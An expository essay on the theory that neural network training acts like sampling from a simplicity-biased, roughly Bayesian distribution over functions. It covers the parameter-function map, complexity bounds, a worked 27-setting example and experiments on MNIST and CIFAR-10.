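# Neural network training as sampling from a distribution over functions, and what that explains

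## Training as a random draw of a function

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Nearly every training procedure starts from random values and takes the examples in a random order, so training the same network twice on the same data produces different numbers and often different answers to new questions. Since 2018, researchers, many of them around the physicist Ard Louis at Oxford, have developed a theory that treats each finished training as one random draw from a probability distribution over functions. They study the shape of that distribution and how much of it exists before training begins. According to the sampling account, the distribution is the Bayesian posterior or something close to it.

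### Runs and seeds

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Most are weights, which multiply the signals passing between the network's units. The rest are biases, which shift a unit's total up or down and are unrelated to the "inductive bias" discussed below. A small image classifier may have a million parameters, and a large language model may have many billions.

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct labels. For each parameter, gradient descent computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates these slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, or a variant such as Adam.

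Engineers start gradient descent at random by drawing each parameter from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. Starting every parameter at the same value works badly, because units that begin identical receive identical updates and stay identical.

A run is the training of one network from initial to final parameters. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, chiefly the initial parameters and the order of the data. Running the same code with the same seed reproduces the run, apart from small differences in how hardware does arithmetic.

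van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much the seed matters for language models. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within a size, accuracy on standard tests barely changed with the seed, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. Individual answers changed a good deal more. Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, settled at about 0.5 between the multiple-choice answers of a model and those of its twin trained with seed 0. So ten runs can yield ten models that score alike and still disagree on many particular questions. These models are small by current standards, and the figure could be different for larger ones.

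### The memorisation puzzle

Overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples, predict well, often better than smaller networks. By textbook statistics, they should predict badly, because they resemble a curve with more free coefficients than data points. Such a curve can pass through every point exactly, including any measurement errors, and take any value between the points.

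An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) sharpened this into a puzzle. They trained a reduced version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each training image. It labelled every training image correctly and got 85.75% of unseen test images right. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings. It fitted all the random labels too, taking longer only by a small constant factor, but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

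Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of prediction from examples, explains good predictions by limits on the functions a learner can produce. If a learner can produce only a limited class of functions and one of them fits a large sample, a theorem guarantees that this function will probably do about as well on new data from the same source. The random-label experiment shows that a network of this kind, trained in the ordinary way, has no such limit. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theorems remain true, but their conditions are not met. The theory also allows a learner to do well without the guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long theoretical treatment of deep learning, draws a similarly moderate conclusion from the experiment, that bounds based only on the architecture are usually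 too weak and an informative account must include something else, such as the geometry of the data or the behaviour of the algorithm.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on rules that map seven bits to 0 or 1. They trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested on the other 64, so 2^64 (roughly 2 × 10^19) functions fit the training data perfectly and differ only on the test inputs. A learner that picked uniformly among these functions would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did far better than chance when the rule was simple, though different initial parameters led to many different functions.

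A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function to another when both fit the training data, and trained networks must have a strong one. The 2025 paper also separates the question of why such networks generalise at all from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do somewhat better, which discussions of the puzzle tend to conflate. For the Inception network, random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two standard guards against overfitting, raised the test score from 85.75% to 89.05%. A theory of inductive bias must first explain the much larger rise from 10% to 85.75%.

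There is still no agreed explanation of why trained networks predict well. The popular answer is that training tends to produce simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this answer is incomplete, because they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to good predictions.

### Three distributions over functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the inductive bias in the parameter-function map, which does not depend on training. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, but whether the network generalises depends on the function it computes. The parameter-function map takes each setting θ of the parameters to the function f that the network computes. It sends many settings to the same function, and some functions get vastly more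 settings than others.

In this work, a "function" means the outputs a network gives on a stated set of inputs, regardless of how it computes them. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) used inputs from a training set and a test set, with two possible labels. Every network counted had fitted the training set, so a function was a string of 0s and 1s, one digit for each test image. This restriction makes counting possible, but two networks that agree on the test images count as the same function even if they disagree on every image outside the two sets.

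The prior P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute f, before any training:

$$P(f) = \int_{\Theta_f} P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here P_par is the distribution the parameters are drawn from, and Θ_f is the set of parameter settings that the parameter-function map sends to f. The integral gives the total probability of that set. When P_par is roughly flat, P(f) is approximately the fraction of parameter space's volume that maps to f.

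Now bring in a training set S. The posterior is the same probability among only those settings that fit S:

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

P(S|f) is 1 if f labels every example in S correctly, and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. Conditioning on the data therefore rules out the functions that mislabel any example and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. The subscript stands for Bayes because the formula is Bayes' rule. It implies nothing about beliefs or reasoning inside the network.

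Guess-and-check samples this posterior exactly, without using gradients. It draws all the parameters at random, tests them on S, and redraws them all until a setting fits. It is impractical for training a network of any size on a realistic data set, because P(S) is then extremely small.

Real training uses an optimiser, so it has a distribution of its own. The optimiser distribution P_SGD(f|S) is the share of training runs on S, over random seeds, that end at f:

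$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S) = \int_{\theta_{\text{end}} \in \Theta_f} \int P_{\text{SGD}}(\theta_{\text{end}}|\theta_0, S)\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta_0)\, d\theta_0\, d\theta_{\text{end}}$$

Each training run starts from randomly drawn parameters θ₀, which SGD updates to final parameters θ_end that determine a function. Mingard and colleagues estimated the distribution of these functions from between 10,000 and a million runs per experiment. They normally stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, discarded runs that never reached that point, and counted how often each function appeared. A function that SGD reaches once in a billion runs will almost never appear in such a count.

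These definitions don't imply that P_SGD equals P_B. In 2018, Valle Pérez and his co-authors made what they called an informal assumption that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. In later measurements, the two distributions were close on small image and text problems, with some differences that depended on the training settings.

The sampling account solves the memorisation puzzle only if the volume hypothesis is also true. This hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. If so, and if training draws settings roughly in proportion to volume, most runs will generalise, even though far more functions generalise badly than well. Either premise could be false while the other is true. Experiments suggest that the prior is heavily weighted towards simple functions, which supports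 the volume hypothesis when the function to be learned is simple.

### An example with 27 settings

A simple example is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. The parameters w₁, w₂ and b each independently take the value −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely settings, few enough to write out the whole parameter-function map.

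With b = −1, the total exceeds zero only when w₁ = w₂ = 1 and the input is (1,1). That setting computes "x₁ and x₂", and the other eight compute "always 0". With b = 0, four settings compute "always 0" and the other five compute five different functions. With b = 1, the four settings with no negative weight compute "always 1", and the other five again compute five different functions.

Then let the training set S hold a single example: on input (1,1) the correct output is 1. Ten of the 27 settings pass.

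| Function | Output on (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Settings out of 27 | Posterior P_B | Share of runs, error-correcting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4/10 | 14/27 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 4/27 |
| x₁ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 3/27 |
| x₂ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 3/27 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/27 |
| 1 except on (1,0) | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/27 |
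| 1 except on (0,1) | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/27 |
| neither x₁ nor x₂ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not x₁ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not x₂ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ but not x₂ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ but not x₁ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Always 0" has the largest prior, 12/27, but one example rules it out. "Always 1" goes from 4/27 to (4/27) ÷ (10/27) = 4/10. Each of the other six remaining functions goes from 1/27 to 1/10, so "always 1" is still four times as probable as any of them.

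Thirteen of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs appear. No single unit of this form can compute two of the missing ones, "exactly one input is 1" (XOR) and its opposite. The third, "not both", is missing only because the grid of values is so coarse, since b = 3 with both weights at −2 would compute it. The coarse grid also explains why twelve settings give "always 0" and only four give "always 1". In eight of those twelve, the total is exactly zero on some input, which the unit counts as a 0. The probabilities would be uneven even without this grid. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for units of this kind without b and with n inputs, the average probability of a function is 2⁻ⁿ divided by the number of functions that output 1 equally often. This favours functions that output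 mostly 0s or mostly 1s.

The last column shows how an optimiser can change the distribution. A hard threshold gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so this example uses the perceptron rule, a related method from the 1950s. When the unit wrongly outputs 0, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b, and repeats until the answer is right. On the input (1,1), each update adds 1 to all three parameters. A run that starts at w₁ = w₂ = 0, b = −1 gets (1,1) wrong, moves to w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = 0, and stops there, computing "x₁ or x₂". Of the 27 starting points, 14 end at "always 1", about 52% against a posterior of 40%. "x₁ and x₂" falls from 10% to about 4%. Both columns use the same initial distribution and data, so the difference comes from the rule, which pushes every parameter upwards and so adds its own inductive bias.

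### Three questions about a trained network

One run of the perceptron rule might end at "x₁ and x₂", but explaining why such runs usually end in a certain sort of function requires looking at the whole distribution of outcomes. The table shows that about half of all runs end at "always 1", mostly because the rule raises b along with the weights. Evidence about the distribution comes from many runs, or from calculations used in place of them.

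The table shows that "x₁ and x₂" is a rare outcome, but it doesn't explain why this run ended in that function. The run began at w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = −1, which already fitted the example, so the rule never changed the weights or bias. None of the other 26 starting points leads to this function.

Why this network computes its function the way it does is a separate question. A network's mechanism is its parts and how they interact to produce its outputs, and different mechanisms can compute the same function. For example, the settings w₁ = w₂ = 0, b = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = b = 1 both compute "always 1", so their outputs are identical. But if b is set to zero in each, the first unit outputs 0 on every input, while the second computes "x₁ or x₂".

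Researchers who study real networks have made similar distinctions. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite one from the philosophy of machine learning, between opacity about what a trained model has learned and opacity about how it learned it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most researchers who study mechanisms ask which computations a model performs but not why those computations developed. They also note that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds has already chosen, perhaps without noticing, to treat the details of each seed as noise.

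Biderman and colleagues illustrate the confusion this causes with data attribution, the attempt to find the training examples most responsible for something a model does. One kind of method estimates what would happen if engineers reshuffled the data and trained again. Another holds the actual run fixed and estimates how much each example contributed to that specific model. Examples that come late in a run have more influence on the final model, so an example can matter much more in the actual run than on average over reshuffled ones. Biderman and colleagues report that papers commonly confuse the two kinds of estimate.

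## Why random parameters favour simple functions

In the 27-setting example, sixteen settings computed one of the two constant functions, and each of the other eleven functions came from a single setting. Many larger networks favour simple functions far more strongly. Part of the explanation comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. The rest depends on the network's design, and some designs don't favour simple functions.

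### Complexity and probability

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program does much better than one that contains the whole string. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long strings but can matter a lot for short ones. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so researchers use an estimate K̃(x), usually from a compression algorithm.

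In the 1960s and 1970s Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin connected this measure to probability. Suppose a general-purpose computer runs a program made of random bits. Any particular program of length l has probability 2^−l, so the shortest program for x gives x a probability of at least 2^−K(x). Levin proved that all the longer programs for x add no more than a constant factor. The probability of x is therefore within a constant factor of 2^−K(x), a result called the coding theorem.

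A network's parameter-function map is much less powerful than a general-purpose computer. For maps of this more limited kind, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that keeps only the upper limit. Take a map f with a finite list of inputs, whose size is set by a number n. A program of fixed length can run every input through f and tabulate how often each output x appears, which gives its probability P(x). From that table the program can build a code with short codewords for common outputs, about 1 − log₂P(x) bits for output x. An output with probability 1/1024 gets a codeword of about 11 bits, and the fixed program plus those 11 bits describe it completely. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

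$$K(x|f,n) \le -\log_2 P(x) + O(1), \quad\text{or}\quad P(x) \le 2^{-K(x|f,n) + O(1)}$$

Here K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program for x when f and n are available for free, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on x. To get something they could test, Dingle and his co-authors replaced the true complexity with the estimate:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. Some later papers write +b, which only changes the sign of the constant. This practical form is an assumption motivated by the proof, and its support is mostly empirical. In one test, the map took RNA sequences 55 letters long to the patterns of bonds they fold into. The fitted values were a = 0.32 and b = 3.2, so an extra 30 bits of complexity lowers the upper bound on an output's probability by a factor of about 780. The form also worked for a model of circadian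 rhythms and a model of financial trading.

The bound applies only if the map has many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a nonlinear rule. The map must also not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which a short program can print but a compression algorithm treats as complex. Most importantly, the rule must be much simpler than a typical output. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet this last condition. Their rule is to read a list of parameters, place them in the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. The length of this description grows only logarithmically with n, the number of input bits, whereas writing out a typical function of n bits takes 2^n bits.

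Dingle and colleagues showed that a complex rule can strongly favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. They multiplied 32-bit strings by a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s and recorded which entries of each product were negative. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. When they instead built the matrix from one simple row, shifted by one place each time, the common outputs were simple. The random matrix resembles a layer of network weights, but in this experiment it is a fixed part of the rule. In the parameter-function map the weights are the inputs, so their randomness doesn't make the rule complex.

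Even when every condition holds, the map need not be biased, because a uniform distribution also satisfies the bound, as Louis (2025) notes in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*. The theory only predicts that if a map of this kind strongly favours some outputs, those outputs will be simple. Experiments are needed to find out whether neural networks are biased, and how strongly.

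Joar Skalse, one of the researchers behind this work, gave a more direct intuition in the discussion under *Why neural networks generalise*, a post on the Alignment Forum. If a function has a large volume in parameter space, many of the parameters must be redundant, so a shorter description of the function should exist. In the 27-setting example, "always 1" leaves the weights some freedom, whereas "x₁ and x₂" fixes all three parameters. Similarly, if a hidden unit in a large network stays at zero on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function.

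### The functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez and his co-authors measured the bias in a network small enough to sample thoroughly. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output, with about 2,000 parameters in total. The hidden units were ReLUs, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A function here is a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. They checked that the network could express almost all of these functions.

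They drew the parameters at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies varied by as many orders of magnitude as the sample could reveal. If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The result hardly changed when they switched between normal and uniform distributions for the parameters and tried several spreads.

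The authors' best-known figure, that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude, is an extrapolation. Ten billion draws can't measure a probability much below 10^−10. The measured part of the curve followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln N_O}, \qquad N_O = 2^{128}$$

This formula has no adjustable constants. It gives a probability of about 1% for the most common function and about 3 × 10^−41 for the rarest. It fits the available data well, but the experiment could not observe most of the 39 orders of magnitude between those two probabilities.

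The simplicity of the common functions was measured by Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm stores as it works through a string. Repetitive strings have few patterns and so low complexity. In a sample of 10^8 draws, every high-probability function had low LZ complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially with increasing complexity, as the bound predicts. The analysis excluded functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance greatly overstates the probability of a very rare function.

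The Boolean result covers only seven-bit inputs, so the paper also reports a check on CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers took 1,000 random images, drew 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network (a type designed for images) and recorded how each setting labelled the images. They could not estimate the probability of a particular labelling by counting, so they calculated it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution that describes the outputs of a randomly initialised network exactly when its layers are infinitely wide and approximately when they are finite. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a differently labelled input close by. Labellings with a lower ratio had higher probability, and the correlation was strong. I would put less weight on this than on the Boolean result, since it rests on 250 labellings and an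 approximation, but it suggests that the bias isn't limited to seven-bit inputs.

### Large weights and the chaotic regime

These experiments couldn't fully test whether the bias towards simplicity explains generalisation. ReLU networks have this bias under almost any distribution of their parameters, so researchers couldn't weaken it to see whether generalisation got worse. Mingard and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

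The behaviour of a deep tanh network depends strongly on the spread σ_w of its random weights. When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, in which the signals from two similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. When σ_w is large, it is in a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. ReLU networks have no such chaotic regime, because multiplying all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by the same positive number rescales its output without changing the pattern of its responses.

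The experiment again used seven-bit inputs, with ten layers of 40 units and 10^8 random parameter settings for each σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 the bias was weaker, but the simplest functions were still estimated to be about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

There are far more complex functions than simple ones, because the number of strings with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. At σ_w = 1, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat. With a slightly weaker bias, complex functions dominate. If P(f) fell only as 2^−0.9K, for example, functions with a complexity of 110 bits would together be about a thousand times as probable as those with 10 bits.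 At σ_w = 8, each simple function still had an advantage of 10^25, but almost all random networks computed complex functions.

In the training experiment described in the previous section, both kinds of network were trained from 1,000 random initialisations. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made far more errors. They usually settled on functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 networks usually settled on functions simpler than it. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly.

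A further test used 100 training inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. A learner that picked at random among the remaining functions got steadily worse as this limit rose, because it had more wrong functions to choose from. For the σ_w = 1 network, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference. The network could express complex functions but almost never arrived at them, which helps to explain why a network able to memorise random labels can still generalise on real ones.

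The same happened on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, where larger σ_w and more layers gave tanh networks a more complex prior and worse test accuracy. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the simpler prior.

This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and generalisation in networks that are all alike. But the experiment isn't perfectly controlled, since larger initial weights also change the path gradient descent takes. It does show that the bound alone doesn't explain why networks generalise, because the bound still holds deep in the chaotic regime. In that regime, as Louis points out, P(f) approaches a uniform distribution and the bound for simple functions is far above their actual probability.

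### The parts that create the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated which parts of a network produce the preference for simple functions. They drew random weights for many architectures with two continuous inputs and evaluated each network on a regular grid of points to produce a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by its frequencies, which are higher in finely striped pictures, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by LZ compression. The three measures agreed closely.

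ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures at every depth and weight scale tested, with almost no variation between draws. Close relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, behaved similarly. Tanh, sine and Gaussian units produced pictures whose complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer width had no effect.

Layer normalisation and residual connections, both standard in modern networks, favoured simple functions. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, so the size of the weights stops affecting complexity. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives signals a route around the nonlinear units, and they kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks. Modern language models therefore combine parts that raise complexity with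 parts that keep it low. Untrained GPT-2 models with random weights still generated fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens, and swapping their activation function had a similar effect to swapping it in the small networks. This test covered only untrained transformers, so it doesn't show how much of the preference for simplicity survives training on a large body of text.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency, by using its parameters directly as the strengths of waves of different frequencies. With random parameters, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it was practically useless at generalising. So neural networks don't inherently favour simple functions. The team thinks engineers have in effect selected for this preference by keeping the components that worked well on real data.

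### Simple functions with little volume

The bound implies that probable functions are simple, but not that simple functions are probable. In the proof, an output gets a short codeword because it is common, but an output can also have a short description that has nothing to do with the map. A commenter on *Why neural networks generalise* pointed out that the bound would hold even for a network that could only compute constant functions. Every other function would have probability zero, however simple it was.

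A simple output can still be improbable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives an example from RNA. Two folded shapes of 15-letter sequences are both symmetric and have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, yet one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rare shape contains several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form, and only specially ordered sequences produce it.

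Skalse's example for neural networks is the identity function, which copies a binary number from input to output. The program is very short, but a fully connected network can't reuse one copying rule for every bit. It needs suitable weights for each position, so the function has a small volume. According to Skalse, a network trained only on odd numbers doesn't reliably copy even ones. The last bit of every odd number is 1, so "always 1" and "copy the last input bit" both fit the training data for that output, and the network may learn "always 1". In the 27-setting example, "always 1" also had a higher posterior than "x₁", which copies an input. Skalse says the same difficulty affects palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions.

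The 2019 paper also explains why such cases seldom turn up in random samples. If an output falls far below the ceiling, every input that produces it must itself be unusually simple, and simple inputs are scarce. The authors derived a limit on the total probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling:

$$\sum_{x \text{ at least } \Delta \text{ bits below}} P(x) \le 2^{-\Delta + 1 + O(1)}$$

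Ignoring the unknown constant, all the outputs at least ten bits below the ceiling together have at most about 1/500 of the probability. The paper reports roughly this decline in several maps, including a small two-layer neural network. So a random draw will almost always give a function whose probability is fairly near the ceiling for its complexity. But if the task is copying numbers, the target is one particular function, which may still have a small volume and so rarely be drawn.

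### Which kind of simplicity

The claim that random parameters favour simple functions is informative only if simplicity is defined by a measure chosen independently of the network. Otherwise, one could define the complexity of f as −log₂P(f), and the claim would be true by definition for any biased map from parameters to functions.

Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tried several measures of complexity. Besides LZ complexity, they used the length of the shortest logical formula for a function and two measures of how easily its output changes when a few input bits flip. Probability fell as complexity rose on every measure. Skalse takes this agreement as a reason to expect the same result for the ideal measure, whatever it is.

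A critic in the discussion under *Why neural networks generalise* replied that the measures agree because they are all applied to the same simplified object, a string of bits. Turning images or other continuous inputs into bits discards the distances between inputs, which most learning methods depend on, so measures that agree on the strings might disagree about the original functions. Another commenter suggested that networks prefer smoothness, which would help them fill gaps between training examples but not discover arbitrary short programs. Skalse answered that the identity function is also very smooth, yet networks fail to learn it.

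*Neural Redshift* partly answers the objection about distances, because its experiments used continuous inputs and found a similar preference with measures that take distance into account. But the inputs were only two-dimensional, and networks with similar scores produced visibly different patterns, so no single number fully describes the bias.

Entropy is too crude a measure of complexity here. It depends only on the proportion of 1s among a function's outputs, so an alternating string has the same entropy as a random one with equally many 0s and 1s. Valle Pérez and his co-authors trained networks on targets that all had the maximum entropy, and the networks' errors still rose with LZ complexity. LZ complexity is imperfect as well. Networks generalised better than chance on some targets with the highest possible LZ complexity when those targets came from random networks of the same kind.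 On truly random targets they did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The networks were evidently sensitive to some regularity that LZ compression does not detect.

I think the evidence supports a moderate version of the claim. Ordinary networks favour functions that are simple by many reasonable measures, but no one has yet found a measure that predicts exactly which functions they favour. A random network does not approximate Solomonoff's ideal, in which every function with a short program has a substantial probability.

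### When the target is complex

A preference for simple functions is useful only if the target function is simple. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target. A bias towards simplicity therefore improves a learner's performance on simple targets and worsens it on complex ones.

Teney and colleagues used an arithmetic task to measure how much a preference for simple functions can hurt learning. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by M, which was 10, 7 or 4. A smaller M makes the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they failed on new examples even though they could fit the training examples perfectly. They then tried other activation functions and multiplied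 the signal entering each unit by an adjustable constant, which shifts the preference towards more complex functions. With the right constant, some of these networks solved all three versions, and the best constant was larger when M was smaller. Networks with other activation functions failed whatever the constant, so matching the overall level of complexity is not enough.

A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn a shortcut in the training data. In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and its label increased with both the digit and the colour's intensity. A network could therefore predict the training labels from either one. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digits was highest in networks that preferred functions of intermediate complexity.

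*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) argues that the volume hypothesis is best seen as a consequence of simplicity bias. It points out that the distribution over functions exists before anyone chooses a task, whereas how well a network generalises depends on the data it is used on, so the hypothesis can't be a fact about the architecture alone.

The remaining premise is that the tasks people care about are simple in the relevant sense. There is some direct evidence for this. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary along about 15 effective dimensions, according to one estimate that Louis cites. He also cites an argument from physics that natural laws tend to produce mathematically simple functions. The success of ordinary networks on so many problems is further evidence, but using it here would be circular because the theory is meant to explain that success.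 Louis describes the general justification for preferring simple hypotheses as disputed.

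## Does gradient descent draw from the same distribution?

A bias in the prior explains how trained networks behave only if training preserves it. Gradient descent could remove the bias or add a stronger one, as the perceptron rule did on a small scale in the 27-setting example. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard and colleagues estimated P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) for the same network, training set and test images, then compared them function by function.

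### Counting the functions that training finds

The main experiment used MNIST, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and trained on 10,000 images. Each function was defined only by its labels for 100 further images, so there were 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions that fit the training set.

The test set had to be small because the method depends on many runs producing the same function. Each extra test image splits the runs among more functions. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, so a million runs for 100 images would become a trillion for 200.

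To estimate P_SGD, the researchers counted how often each function appeared across a million training runs. The loss was the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the network's output and a target of −1 or 1. On the test images, only the sign of the output mattered.

Estimating P_B by guess-and-check wasn't feasible for 10,000 images, so the team calculated it for an infinitely wide version of the network, using the Gaussian process from the earlier CIFAR-10 check on simplicity bias.

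### The Gaussian-process approximation

A network's output is a sum of signals from the last hidden layer, each multiplied by its own random weight. The central limit theorem says that a sum of very many small, independent random terms follows a bell curve. As *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) explains, the same reasoning applies at every layer. When the layers become infinitely wide, the outputs of a random network on any list of inputs follow a joint bell curve with mean zero. Its shape depends only on the kernel K, which measures how strongly the outputs on two inputs vary together across random networks:

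$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[f_\theta(x)\, f_\theta(x')\right]$$

The kernel follows from the architecture and the spread of the weights by a layer-by-layer calculation, so nobody has to sample any networks. Fitting the training data then means conditioning this bell curve on the known outputs. For training inputs X with targets y, the output on a new input x* again follows a bell curve, with

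$$\mu = K(x^*,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y, \qquad \sigma^2 = K(x^*,x^*) - K(x^*,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,K(X,x^*)$$

Suppose there is one training image with target 1, and each output has variance 1 before training. If the kernel between the training image and a test image is 0.9, the test output has mean 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. It is positive in about 98% of draws, so nearly every network in the posterior gives the two images the same label. With a kernel value of 0.2, the share drops to about 58%.

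In the real experiment, each draw produced outputs for all 100 test images, and the signs of those outputs defined a function. The researchers made a million draws and counted how often each function appeared. They allowed the training outputs a variance of 0.002 around their targets, to imitate a training loss that is low but not zero. This differs slightly from the posterior defined earlier, which requires only correct labels.

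Most classifiers are trained with a different loss, cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. The posterior then has no exact formula, so Mingard and his co-authors approximated it with a bell curve, using a method called expectation propagation. This method tends to underestimate probabilities, so they multiplied all the estimates for each system by one constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST but about 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. The cross-entropy results are therefore better evidence about which functions are more probable than about how probable they are.

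### The MNIST result

With mean squared error, the SGD and Gaussian-process distributions were close. The same few tens of functions, out of about 10^30, held 90% of the probability in each. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. For the most probable functions, the two probability estimates usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%.

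Accuracy alone makes some overlap inevitable, since only 166,751 of the possible functions make three mistakes or fewer, but that is still thousands of times more than the few tens that dominated both samples. SGD and the Gaussian process tended to misclassify the same images, and because mistakes on different images were nearly independent, this accounts for much of the overlap between the functions they produced.

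The researchers also built functions with a chosen number of mistakes by flipping correct test labels at random, and calculated P_B for each. The logarithm of P_B fell almost linearly with the number of mistakes. Over half of all functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, so accurate functions can dominate only if each is many orders of magnitude more probable than a typical function. A million SGD runs never reach functions with so many mistakes, so nobody can check the same curve for SGD. The researchers could only conjecture that it has the same shape.

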